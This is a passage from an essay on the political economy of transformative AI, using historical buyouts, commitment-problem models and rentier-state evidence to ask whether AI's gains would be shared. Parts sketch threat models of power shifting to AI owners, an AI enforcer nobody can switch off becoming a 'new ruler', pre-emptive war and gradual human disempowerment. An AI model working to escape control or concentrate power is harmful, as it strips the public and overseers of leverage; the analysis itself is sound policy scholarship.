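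Bramall disputes the claim that nobody lost. He argues that people with access to cheap state goods, who could resell them at the market price, became a new class of rentiers who account for much of the wealth inequality in China today. A reform can create a new elite even if nobody becomes poorer. Nobody does when a factory resells its own 100 tonnes, but if an official diverts steel meant for the factory, the factory loses.

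A dual-track policy for AI might guarantee today's lawyers their current hours at their current fees and open all additional legal work to machines. If the amount of legal work grew a hundredfold, the guarantee would cost relatively little. However, Chinese factories needed the steel they received under the plan, while clients would not need the guaranteed hours if AI did legal work better and almost for free. It would then make more sense to pay the lawyers a pension without requiring the work.

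### When nobody knows who will lose

All four buyouts compensated people with recorded claims. But many people who lose from AI won't know in advance that they will. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) shows how this uncertainty can defeat a change that most people would support once it was in place.

In their example, with the gains and losses converted into dollars, 60 of 100 voters work in an old industry and 40 in a new one. A reform would bring $200 to each worker in the new industry and to each of the 20 people from the old industry who manage to switch. The other 40 would lose $200 each. So 60 people would gain, and the reform would pass if everybody knew who they were. But the workers in the old industry know only that one in three of them will manage to switch. On average they expect to lose about $67, so all 60 vote against the reform.

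If voters reject the reform, they never find out who would have gained, so they have no reason to change their minds. Fernandez and Rodrik suggest that this helps explain trade reforms in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments imposed the reforms against the wishes of businesses, which later became the reforms' strongest defenders.

The obvious reply is to insure everybody. The 60 winners could promise $200 to anyone who loses, which would cost them about $133 each and still leave them each $67 better off. Workers in the old industry would then risk nothing, and all 100 people would have reason to vote for the reform. China's dual-track system did something similar by keeping everyone's existing deal, so nobody had to predict who would lose. But Fernandez and Rodrik point out that the winners are a majority after the reform and could vote to stop paying.

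With AI, the guarantee that would reassure a frightened elite could cover everyone. In the economy that grows from 100 to 1,000, guaranteeing every person's current income would cost at most 100, or a tenth of the new output. But the guarantee wouldn't give the public much of the surplus.

Uncertainty can also make people too willing to accept a change. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 90 of the 100 voters work in the old industry. The reform brings $300 each to 20 of them and to the ten people already in the new industry, while the other 70 lose about $67 each. Workers in the old industry expect to gain $15 on average, so everyone votes for a reform that will hurt 70 of the 100 voters. Once those 70 know they have lost, they can vote to reverse it.

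Ciccone (2001), in a reply also called *Resistance to Reform*, argues that such a reform might still survive because people move into the activities that benefit from it and then defend it. He concludes that uncertainty about who will lose doesn't always favour the status quo. With AI, fewer people might be able to switch, since machines would do the new jobs too, but people who bought shares in AI companies could also come to defend it.

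Fernandez and Rodrik's second example is the more worrying for AI. People might accept AI because each hopes to be among the winners, then discover that they are among the 70 who lose and that the economy can no longer run without it. A second vote wouldn't help them much. This is a reason to settle compensation before the technology arrives, even if the public already supports it.

### Paying one blocker may attract others

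If a government pays one group to stop blocking AI, other groups may threaten to block it to get paid too. Suppose AI would grow an economy from 100 to 1,000 units, and ten groups that would each lose 15 units can each veto it. Compensating all ten would cost 150 of the 900-unit surplus. But if each group asked for 100, the total would be 1,000, more than the whole surplus, and the deal would collapse even though every group would have gained from a cheaper one. A larger surplus makes it easier to cover every group's losses, but it also leaves more for each group to demand.

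Past buyouts give this objection only slight support. According to Dohlman and colleagues, Congress bought out peanut quotas in 2002, two years before it bought out tobacco quotas. The peanut deal may have encouraged tobacco growers to expect a similar one. But the idea of a tobacco buyout didn't originate with that deal, because a presidential commission had already endorsed one in May 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*.

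The tobacco law also contains two good defences against repeated demands. First, it based quota owners' payments on each farm's quota in 2002. Someone who bought a farm in early 2004 could take over its claim, but a later increase in the farm's quota wouldn't have made that claim any larger. Second, it ended the privilege that owners were paid to give up. The U.S. Code's *Contract payments to tobacco quota holders* says owners received their money "in exchange for the termination" of the quotas. From 2005, anyone could grow tobacco anywhere. A bar association that took compensation for allowing AI into the courts but kept its power to license legal work could later demand more compensation.

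These defences are less useful against governments and armies. A government can abolish a quota, but a general who has given up one privilege still has his soldiers. Giving him a continuing stake in the new economy, which he would lose by wrecking it, would be safer than paying him once for his cooperation.

### Paying people who don't deserve it

Some claims are so unjust that paying them seems wrong even if it works. Campaigners against slavery argued that nobody could rightfully own another person, yet the British government compensated slave owners for their loss. The payments still cause anger. AAIHS reports that the Treasury posted on Twitter that Britain had used the money to "buy freedom" for enslaved people and hadn't paid off the debt until 2015. The Treasury deleted the post, which Caribbean leaders who campaign for reparations denounced.

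The best defence of paying the owners is that it may have ended slavery sooner. If refusing to pay had delayed abolition by five years, more than 800,000 people would have spent those years enslaved. Someone can pay a ransom to save a hostage without believing that the kidnapper has earned it. But this defence justifies paying only the minimum the owners would have accepted, and nobody knows whether they would have settled for £10 million. It also doesn't justify leaving the enslaved with nothing, since the government could have compensated them too, at greater expense.

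Most elites that could block AI have far better claims to compensation than slave owners had. A surgeon who trained for 15 years under the existing rules loses something real if those rules change. A company that got its monopoly by bribing officials hasn't earned compensation, though it might still be able to demand it. The public could reasonably pay the surgeon for the loss, and pay the company only if fighting it would cost more than paying it.

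Buyouts can also preserve the power they were meant to remove. The samurai gave up their stipends and became the main owners of the national banks. An elite that received 465 units in the earlier example would have nearly half the country's income and could use it to buy newspapers and fund election campaigns. A payment of 15 units would pose much less of a risk.

### Who takes part in the bargain

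Millions of people can't meet to negotiate with the owners of AI companies, although the discussion so far has treated "everyone else" as one person. Holcombe (2018), in *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government*, considers the ability to negotiate the main difference between elites and the rest of the population. Elites face low transaction costs, meaning they can reach a deal without much trouble or expense. The 535 members of the US Congress can all get to know one another, and lobbyists and company heads can get to know them, but most other people have no practical way to join the negotiations.

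Holcombe compares the public to people who live near a steel mill. The mill and its customers agree on a price that suits both, while the neighbours breathe the smoke. He argues that politics can be worse because a law applies to people who had no part in making it, and because the same people keep writing the laws. He accepts that some policies made by elites benefit nearly everybody, but he considers this a side effect, since the people who negotiate a policy choose whatever is worth most to themselves.

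To apply this to AI, suppose that of the 80 units that don't go to the old elite, the owners of AI companies currently get 10 and the public gets 70. AI raises output to 1,000, of which the owners would receive 970, the old elite 5 and the public 25. The owners pay the old elite 200 to drop its opposition. The owners and the old elite are now far richer than before, but the public has lost almost two-thirds of its income. The owners could have restored the public's income by paying it 45 units, but they didn't need its consent.

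Something like this happened in 1833. John Gladstone, a slave owner and British member of Parliament, argued for compensating slave owners and helped calculate how much they would receive, according to the news site Quartz. Enslaved people, who had no seat in Parliament, received nothing.

Other economists are more hopeful. Holcombe cites Gary Becker, who argued that politicians have an incentive to find cheaper ways of reaching any goal, because that leaves more to divide. Donald Wittman went further and argued that democracies keep the cost of political bargaining low enough to produce efficient results. Holcombe doubts this but suggests changing the rules so that bargains cost less. For example, someone who values an object at $90 won't sell it to someone who values it at $100 if the deal costs $20 to arrange, but will if better rules cut that cost to $5.

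Political parties and unions already make it easier for the public to bargain. A worker in California can't negotiate with an AI company alone, but unions could press the governor to sign nine bills on her behalf. Holcombe admits that pessimism may still be right even if better rules are possible. Elites write many of the rules, and they may prefer to bargain only with each other.

American environmental policy suggests that large groups seldom bargain directly, even when they could gain from it. *Williamson and Coase*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that no major US environmental policy has relied mainly on Coase's approach, and attributes the choice of rules to interest groups seeking advantages. The public's share of an AI economy would therefore probably have to come from a law that automatically gives everyone the same payment, so that nobody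 has to negotiate for it.

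## Why promises to share or compensate may be broken

A later government could repeal a law that gives everyone a share of an AI economy, or stop paying an elite that had given up its power in return for compensation. Most bargains over transformative AI would exchange something now, such as permission to build it, for money paid years later. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that because nobody can guarantee the later payments, powerful groups often fail to make deals that would leave everyone richer.

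### The case for expecting good bargains

The political Coase theorem implies that people will buy out a wasteful privilege unless something obstructs the bargaining. Suppose a ruler's monopoly earns him $1 billion a year and costs everyone else $5 billion. They could pay him $2 billion a year to give it up, and both sides would gain.

Gary Becker and Donald Wittman thought politics tends to produce such deals. Becker argued that competition between pressure groups pushes governments towards efficient policies. In the example, the people losing $5 billion can spend more on lobbying than the ruler who gains $1 billion. Wittman made his case for democracies, but Acemoglu thinks the argument hardly depends on democracy, and a dictator can indeed collect more from rich subjects than from poor ones.

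A poor country's strange policies might suit its circumstances, so they don't refute the theorem. Acemoglu therefore compares similar people under different rules. North and South Korea both had incomes of about $770 a head in 1950, but later estimates are $12,152 for the South and $1,183 for the North. The two countries' first leaders may have honestly disagreed about economics, but by the 1980s the North's policies were clearly failing, and its leaders kept them anyway.

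His other example is the English Puritans. In 1630, one group founded Massachusetts Bay, which historians often praise for its institutions. At about the same time, another group settled Providence Island in the Caribbean, where they immediately adopted slavery and made most of their money by attacking Spanish ships.

These cases are good evidence that bad policies can last because they suit the people in charge, but weaker evidence about why nobody bought those people out. North Korea's leaders may have distrusted any offer of compensation, or they may have wanted power more than money.

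### Nobody to enforce the deal

If a builder takes a deposit and disappears, the customer can sue, and a court can seize the builder's assets. The state enforces that contract, but no stronger body can enforce a promise made by the state itself, so whoever controls the state can break that promise.

Acemoglu describes a commitment problem with two halves. The first is that a ruler who keeps power can't make a binding promise to use it fairly. He might promise AI companies a 30% tax rate, then raise it to 90% once they have built their data centres. He might also promise the public a dividend from AI and cut it once people stop protesting.

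A ruler who gives up power in return for compensation may not receive it, because he can no longer force anyone to pay him. The government that replaced Japan's samurai, for example, cut the payments it owed them.

In Acemoglu's model, the economy would reach its full output if either the ruler could commit to a tax rate or the citizens could commit to paying him a pension after he left. Bargaining power would affect only how they divided the gains. If neither side can commit and both ignore the future, the ruler takes everything he can tax. People expect this, so they choose less productive work that he can't tax, and both sides end up poorer.

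In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) used a laboratory experiment to test the effect of commitment. Overall, groups did better when participants had more ways to commit themselves, as the theory predicts. But experimenters can enforce whatever promises the rules allow, while in politics the difficulty is finding someone to enforce them.

### What keeps a ruler honest

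A ruler may keep a promise because he would lose by breaking it. Suppose an economy produces output Y every year, and he has promised to take only a share s. He values a dollar next year at β dollars now. If he keeps his promise forever, his income is worth sY + βsY + β²sY and so on, which adds up to sY/(1−β). If he seizes everything this year, he gets Y, but people then stop producing anything he can reach, and he gets nothing afterwards. He keeps his promise if

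sY/(1−β) ≥ Y, which simplifies to s ≥ 1−β.

With a discount factor (β) of 0.9, a ruler who could take everything will settle for a 10% share if he expects to collect it for a long time.

The next table shows how the minimum share changes with his circumstances. Acemoglu's model includes all of them except growth, which is added here.

| Ruler's situation (β = 0.9) | Smallest share that keeps him honest |
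|---|---|
| Never loses power | 10% |
| Has a 10% chance each year of losing power to a rival | 19% |
| Has a 30% chance each year of losing power to a rival | 37% |
| Citizens have a 50% chance of removing him before he can enjoy what he seized | 5% |
| Output grows by 5% a year | 5.5% |
| Could go on taking 40% of output every year after breaking his promise | 46% |
| Could go on taking 95% of output every year after breaking his promise | 95.5% |

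An insecure ruler is less likely to keep a promise to share gains, because he may lose power before he can collect the later payments he would get for keeping it. A politician in a close race might therefore welcome AI to please voters, yet be unreliable about giving them their share. Steady growth makes a ruler more likely to keep his promise, because it makes future payments worth more than what he could seize today.

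The public must also prefer the deal to what it could earn beyond the ruler's reach, so better alternatives for the public can make cooperation harder. If people could produce 85 units untaxed instead of 100 under his rule, they would pay him at most 15. A secure ruler would accept 10, but one with a 10% yearly chance of losing power would need 19, so he and the public could not sustain a deal.

Governments sometimes keep promises for a very long time, as Britain did with the debt it took on to compensate slave owners. But a government that refuses to pay its lenders will struggle to borrow again, and people with a claim on AI income might not have the same leverage over a government that no longer needed anything from them.

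The last two rows of the table are the most worrying for AI. In Acemoglu's model, the income that a ruler can keep taking after breaking a promise comes from natural resources. Machines that ran without human workers could also provide such income. If they produced 95% of output, a ruler would have to receive at least 95.5% of the total to have reason to keep his promise, leaving at most 4.5% for everyone else. In an economy 1,000 times larger, that would still be up to 45 times today's total output. But if machines produced everything, fear of losing future income would give him no reason to leave the public anything.

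### When power is about to shift

Repeated dealings can't protect a promise if one side is about to become much stronger. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon studied this problem in international relations. He started from the puzzle of why wars happen when, because war destroys things, there should always be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer. Robert Powell later extended the reasoning to coups, revolutions and civil wars.

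For example, suppose a government and the owners of an AI company are dividing output of 100 units a year. If they fought now, the government would have an 80% chance of taking control of everything. By next year, the company's systems will be much more powerful, so the government's chance will drop to 20%. A fight in either year would permanently destroy a quarter of output. Both sides value a unit of output next year as much as 0.9 units now.

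If the government fights now, it can expect 80% of 75 units, or 60 a year, which is worth 600 in total. If it waits, the most it can get this year is 100. From next year the owners could also expect 60 units a year by fighting, so they won't accept less, which leaves the government at most 40 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 460, so the government fights.

Both sides would have been better off with a permanent split of 70 units a year for the government and 30 for the owners. The owners could expect only 15 from fighting now, but they can't credibly promise to keep accepting 30 once they can win 60.

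Powell (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Write B for the total value of all present and future output, and M for what each party could secure by fighting. Bargaining fails if

βM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

Party 1 is the party gaining strength. The left side measures how much its power will grow, and the right side measures how much both parties together would save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 390 and the saving is 250, so the condition for a breakdown holds. If the government's chance of winning fell only to 60%, the shift would be 120 and the condition would not hold.

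The example leaves out growth, which is the main reason to expect a bargain over AI. In the next table, output is ten times larger from next year onward if AI goes ahead.

| Effect of AI and of fighting | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting could be worth | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 600 | 460 | Fight |
| Tenfold growth, which fighting now would prevent | 600 | 3,700 | Wait |
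| Tenfold growth, which the winner of a fight now would keep | 5,460 | 3,700 | Fight |
| Tenfold growth, which fighting now would prevent; the owners could later win for certain at no cost | 600 | 100 | Fight |

In the second row, growth makes up for the government's loss of power. In the third row it doesn't, because the government could seize the new technology and get a larger share of the same growth. In the fourth row it doesn't either, because the owners have no reason to leave the government anything after this year.

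Even a little lasting power for the government could be enough, though. Suppose the economy had grown a thousandfold and the owners were sure to win a later fight, but the fight would destroy 1% of output. The owners could then credibly leave the government up to 1,000 units a year. Waiting would be worth as much as 9,100 to the government, compared with 600 for fighting now.

A promise made before transformative AI and due afterwards depends on someone still having the power to enforce it. A company might offer the public 20% of its future output in return for permits to build data centres. While the data centres are unfinished, officials can revoke the permits. Once the company's AI can do most work and perhaps defend its owners, officials may have no comparable threat. Voters who expect this could reasonably demand payment in advance or refuse the permits.

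*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) describes a similar problem with coups, drawing on Acemoglu and Robinson. A government elected by the poor faces a crisis in which the rich could overthrow it. The government would like to buy them off with several years of low taxes. But the crisis will probably be over next year, and then it will want to raise taxes again. The rich expect this, so they stage the coup while they can.

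Political parties sometimes accept clumsy procedures to make their policies harder for opponents to undo. Powell cites a model by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo, which predicts that a party will do this when it is in power but doesn't expect to be there often. A government that expects to lose control over AI companies might impose rigid rules for the same reason, even if more flexible ones would work better.

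Historical evidence on shifts this large is thin. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare". Transformative AI might cause one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one country develops superintelligent AI.

Nuclear weapons weaken that argument. In Fearon's model of two patient countries, fighting is worthwhile for this reason only if the gain from fighting sooner exceeds what the war would destroy. If war is equally destructive now and later, and destroys more than half of what is at stake, the gain is too small even for a country that would go from certain victory to certain defeat by waiting. A country might still attack if it thought AI would soon let its rival win without such destruction.

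### Ways to make a promise binding

A constitution can help by making a ruler easier to remove. In the earlier table, a 50% chance of removing a dishonest ruler in time halves the share he must receive, from 10% to 5%. The threat of removal works only if the courts and the army side with the public when he breaks his promise.

Acemoglu (2006), in *Modeling Inefficient Institutions*, finds that rulers may want to accept such limits when investors need long-term protection. Suppose new data centres could produce 100 units, and a government would be happy to take 30% of that. If investors expect it to take 80% once the buildings are up, they build only enough to produce 10 units, and the government gets 8. If an independent court could hold the government to 30%, investors would build enough to produce all 100 units, and the government would get 30.

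But this example is about protecting investors from the government, while the public may need protection from the investors. A constitutional limit on AI taxes would attract data centres but make it harder to share their profits. Acemoglu finds that elites generally don't create institutions to restrain themselves when they have no trouble attracting investment. Voters can also help remove restraints. In Hungary and Turkey, they supported leaders who weakened the controls on their own power.

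Gradual concessions reduce what either side can gain by cheating at any one step. A government could grant a tenth of its permits each time it received 10 units of compensation, instead of granting them all at once for 100. The side that acts last would still have nothing more to gain by being honest, but an exchange that continues indefinitely avoids this problem.

The parties could also slow the shift in power. In the example of the government and the AI company, the government's chance of winning dropped from 80% to 20% in a year. If it instead dropped by 20 percentage points a year for three years, the shift would not exceed 120 in any year. That is well below the 250 that both sides would save by not fighting, so Powell's condition for a breakdown would not be met. This gives people who care only about power a reason to support a slower pace, but they would need to trust each other to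 maintain it. Slowing down also wouldn't help if the decisive step in AI came all at once.

Transferring ownership in advance is more reliable than promising to share future profits. A company that has promised 20% of its profits can break its promise by not paying. If a public trust already owns 20% of the shares, the company would have to take something away from the trust to avoid sharing, which is more conspicuous and easier to challenge in court. Giving shares directly to millions of people could also create a large group with a reason to defend that ownership.

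Shares can lose their value even if nobody confiscates them. If a trust owns 20 of a company's 100 shares and the company issues another 300 to its founders, the trust's stake falls to 5%. The other owners could also move the best AI systems to a new company that only they own. The trust would need rules against both, and enough votes to enforce them. Even then, its rights would depend on courts that the government or the company might come to control.

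Paying the public in cash avoids some of these problems. But nobody can hand over the technology's output before the technology exists, so the public might have to accept far less than its share would eventually be worth.

An outside guarantor could hold collateral that a party would lose if it broke its promise. Suppose an AI company could gain 1,000 units by refusing to pay the public, and the guarantor had a 50% chance of detecting this and seizing the collateral. The company would have to deposit at least 2,000 units to make cheating unprofitable. Few companies could deposit that much before earning the profits they were promising to share.

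Foreign governments could guarantee each other's promises, but without transformative AI of their own they might become too weak to punish anyone who broke one. A guarantor strong enough to control both sides could also keep for itself any deposit meant to secure the promise.

Some prizes are hard to divide. Two rivals might each insist on controlling the only system able to run a country's army. Suppose each has a 50% chance of winning a fight that would destroy a quarter of the system's value. Fighting would give each an expected 37.5% of the original value, while a coin toss would give each an expected 50%. Powell points out that a random draw is therefore better than fighting, even for a prize that can't be divided. But the loser has to respect the result while still able to fight.

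### The vote as a promise

Britain's elite gradually extended the vote in the nineteenth century, giving poorer people more power to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites did this to prevent revolution. A promise of future transfers would not have been credible while the elite kept control, because it could later break the promise. Extending the vote addressed this problem by changing who would make later decisions.

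A hypothetical country illustrates their model. Only the rich can vote, and 80% of people are poor and earn $10,000 a year, while the other 20% earn $60,000. The government can tax income at up to 40% before people move their activity out of its reach. If it taxed at that rate and divided the revenue equally among everyone, the poor would have $14,000 each and the rich $44,000. A revolution would destroy half the economy but let the poor divide the rest, giving them $12,500 each. The poor are organised enough to revolt only during occasional crises.

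During a crisis, the elite could offer to tax itself at 40%, but it would cancel the tax when the crisis ended. If crises occurred in one year out of five and the discount factor β were 0.9, these temporary transfers would be worth as much to a poor person as a steady income of $11,120, which is less than a revolution would bring. Giving the poor the vote would prevent a revolution because it would bring each of them $14,000 every year.

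Temporary transfers would be enough if crises occurred in more than about 58% of years, because the threat would return so often that the elite would have to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this could explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. A well-organised public may therefore get money without gaining power, then lose the money if it becomes less organised.

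British history broadly fits the theory. Taxes rose from 8.12% of national product in 1867 to 18.8% in 1927. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. The growing number of skilled workers also reduced inequality, so the fall was not all due to redistribution.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected their proposition about when elites extend the vote, according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction. The numerical example shows one problem with the original reasoning. Suppose the elite offered the 40% tax during this crisis and promised the vote at the next one. If the poor believed the promise, the offer would be worth about $130,000 in total to each of them, more than the $125,000 from a revolution, so they would accept it and the elite could delay extending the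 vote. But the elite would have the same reason to delay at the next crisis, and a promise to extend the vote later is no more binding than a promise to pay later.

Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes how Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. The timing suggests that fear of revolution may have prompted the reforms, but the revolutions could also have encouraged them by spreading democratic ideas.

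Elites may not have been able to offer temporary transfers as large as the model assumes. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* cites later research finding that states lacked the means for redistributive taxation before they extended the vote. A ruling elite may avoid building a tax system that others could later use against it. AI owners could have a similar reason to oppose a public register of computing power or a system for paying everyone a dividend, even before either was in use.

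The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered a rival explanation in 2004, in which elites extend the vote without any threat from below. Politicians with a small electorate can win by giving favours to slightly more than half of it. With a larger electorate, the same favours would give each voter too little, so politicians compete by offering public goods, such as clean water, which everyone can use.

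For example, suppose a town has 1,000 voters and $1 million to spend. A politician could give almost $2,000 to each of 501 voters or build a water system worth $1,500 to everyone. The payments would win the election, although voters would receive only $1,000 each on average. If the town extended the vote to 2,000 people, a politician could offer a majority only about $1,000 each, so the water system would win. The original voters would then be better off by an average of $500 each.

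This explanation is more encouraging for a future in which the public can't threaten a revolt, because in it elites share power to improve their own government. But it depends on the rich also needing public goods. Nineteenth-century elites could catch cholera from their neighbours, while owners of transformative AI might be able to buy most services privately.

The vote also binds an elite only if elections decide who controls the economy. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite can't take the vote back once people have it. That assumption is less safe if a government no longer needs the people who would resist, such as soldiers and officials.

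### Could AI enforce the bargain?

AI could make some agreements easier to check. Governments could use it to compare a data centre's electricity use, chip purchases and recorded work for signs that the owner was hiding a forbidden training run. Two rival countries might also build an AI inspection system together that could examine secrets neither would show to the other's officials and report only whether somebody had broken the agreement.

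Before Japan's war with Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and proof would have revealed how Japan planned to fight. A trusted inspector could have confirmed that strength without revealing the plan.

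Better inspection wouldn't solve the problem of shifting power. In Fearon's and Powell's models, both sides already know how strong they are and what each will be able to do next. The declining side fights because it correctly predicts that its rival would break its promise.

AI might also enforce promises directly. A system that managed a public trust could pay dividends automatically, and the software that ran a company's factories could stop running them if the company stopped paying the public. Unlike human officials, these systems wouldn't take bribes or retire, provided they worked as intended.

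But somebody would still control the machines the enforcer ran on. If the company could retrain it or switch it off, the promise would again depend on the company's goodwill. If the government could, the company would have to trust the government. If nobody could, the parties would in effect have created a new ruler, and a mistake in the original agreement might become permanent.

Sharing control could reduce these risks. For example, five institutions might each hold a digital key, and any change to the system could require four of the five keys, so no single institution could cancel the dividend. However, an army could seize the keys or the data centre, and the institutions might all come to depend on the same AI company. The parties would also need to set up the system before power shifted, when AI would be less capable of running it.

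## Allowing the technology and keeping the gains

Most ways of holding an elite to its promises depend on someone being able to punish it for breaking them. Voters can remove a government, workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI that replaces labour could weaken all these threats around the time the gains arrive, so an elite could allow the technology, collect the gains and decide for itself how much to share.

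### What people have had to bargain with

Governments rely on workers for revenue. Taxes on employment made up about 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* If machines replaced most workers, much of that revenue would disappear, and governments would depend on taxing the owners of the machines.

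Companies need workers too, which is why strikes can succeed. Dorrell writes that Hollywood screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the complete ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries they had sought. A port that could run without dockworkers would have had little reason to offer them anything.

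Rulers have also needed people to fight for them. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, uses bronze and iron weapons as an example. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Military AI could concentrate power as bronze did if only a few owners can build armies of drones, or spread it as iron did if almost anyone can.

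However, being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) describes how colonists in South Africa took land from Black farmers partly to get cheap labour, since independent farmers wouldn't have worked for low wages in European-owned mines. European settlers in North America were harder to exploit because they could move to open land and the authorities were less willing to use violence against them. So people get leverage from their labour only if they can withhold it. AI would remove this leverage, but also one of the oldest reasons for forcing people to work.

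### Why manufacturers supported schools

In *Das Human-Kapital*, Oded Galor and Omer Moav (2006) describe an elite that shared its gains because it needed skilled workers. They argue that as industrialists accumulated machinery, they earned more from it if their workers were educated. An individual factory owner had little reason to pay for general schooling, since a worker who learned to read could leave for a competitor. But factory owners as a group could gain from tax-funded schools.

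Suppose a school tax costs manufacturers $1 million a year, and the better-educated workforce raises their profits by $3 million. They should support the tax even if they care nothing about children. Galor and Moav think manufacturers' support for schooling helped break down the old division between capitalists and workers, because workers came to own valuable skills.

In England, school enrolment among ten-year-olds rose from about 40% in 1870 to nearly 100% in 1900. Galor and Moav also found that members of Parliament were more likely to support the Education Act of 1902 if industries in their counties used more skilled labour. This fits their theory, but the act also divided Anglicans from other Protestants, so the vote wasn't only about skilled labour. Democracy was spreading over the same period, and working-class voters wanted schools too.

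Governments would have less financial reason to educate people if machines did the skilled work. Suppose educating a child costs a government $100,000 and raises the child's later earnings by $15,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $180,000, ignoring interest. If AI reduced the gain in earnings to $2,000 a year, the government would get back only $24,000 and lose money on schooling. It might still provide schools because voters wanted them or because education is good in itself.

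### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse that powerful organisations look after people for two reasons: people make money for them and can affect whether they stay in power. AI that did nearly all jobs would remove most of the first reason, and automated police and soldiers could remove much of the second. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of interest in ordinary people the intelligence curse.

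Laine's essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, which later became a chapter of The Intelligence Curse, approaches the problem through wealth. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities across all kinds of work.) He warns that today's power structures could become permanent, because people without money would have no way to rise. Investors now need talented people, who can turn down an offer or start a rival company, but with AI investors could run as many copies of the best worker as they could afford.

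If everybody also had equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes might grow at the same rate. If they grew 1,000-fold, someone who began with $10,000 would have $10 million, and someone who began with $1 billion would have $1 trillion. The poorer person would be comfortable but would have no prospect of catching up.

Workers can get richer even if labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in 12 industrialised economies, technology that reduced labour's share would raise wages. Suppose workers receive 60 of an economy's 100 units of output. If output grew a thousandfold and their share fell to 1%, they would receive 1,000 units and be almost 17 times richer. But a general strike would then directly threaten only about 1% of output, so workers would have lost most of their leverage.

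Drago and Laine expect a worse outcome because they think wages would collapse and governments would have little reason to replace the lost income. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If most revenue came from AI companies, a government would have stronger reasons to please those companies than to please people who paid no tax.

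### Countries that live on oil

The comparison with oil is useful because some governments already get much of their money without taxing their people. Political scientists call these rentier states. Many have treated their people badly, but their records vary widely.

Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Equatorial Guinea became a major oil producer much later than Oman, which probably explains some of the difference.

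Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, began to expand public services while fighting a rebellion in Dhofar province. This explanation supports the leverage argument better than a simple link between oil and poverty would. It also makes AI look more dangerous, because surveillance and automated weapons could remove the threat that leads rulers to provide welfare.

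Norway shows that oil wealth can benefit nearly everyone. Its public fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 a person. But Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, with little corruption and a working legal system. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already quite democratic did not.

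Researchers disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) compared countries with their own pasts over a much longer period and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. This method addresses a serious weakness in Ross's approach, since oil producers may have been autocratic for other reasons before they had any oil.

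Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to protect autocrats only in the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. An AI boom could make rulers harder to remove if it enriched the government directly, but might create rivals to the government if it enriched private companies.

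Money can also fail to reach the public in a democracy. In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) studied Brazilian towns that received royalties from offshore oil. The towns reported spending much more on public services, but their residents' living conditions improved little. This resembles the AI case in that offshore drilling brought money to local governments without creating many local jobs.

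AI differs from oil in ways that could make its gains either more or less widely shared. An oil field keeps producing without much new investment, while an AI company may have to build a better model every few months to keep its customers. Competition could pass much of the gain to those customers through lower prices. But oil states have to plan for when the oil runs out, and they still need human soldiers and officials. Rulers with capable AI might not need such a plan or a paid army.

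### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any elite planning it, through many small decisions to replace them with AI. Each decision could make sense to whoever made it. A company might replace its accountants to save money, and a ministry might replace its analysts because the AI wrote better reports. Eventually few institutions would need people to do anything, so fewer would have to respond when people objected.

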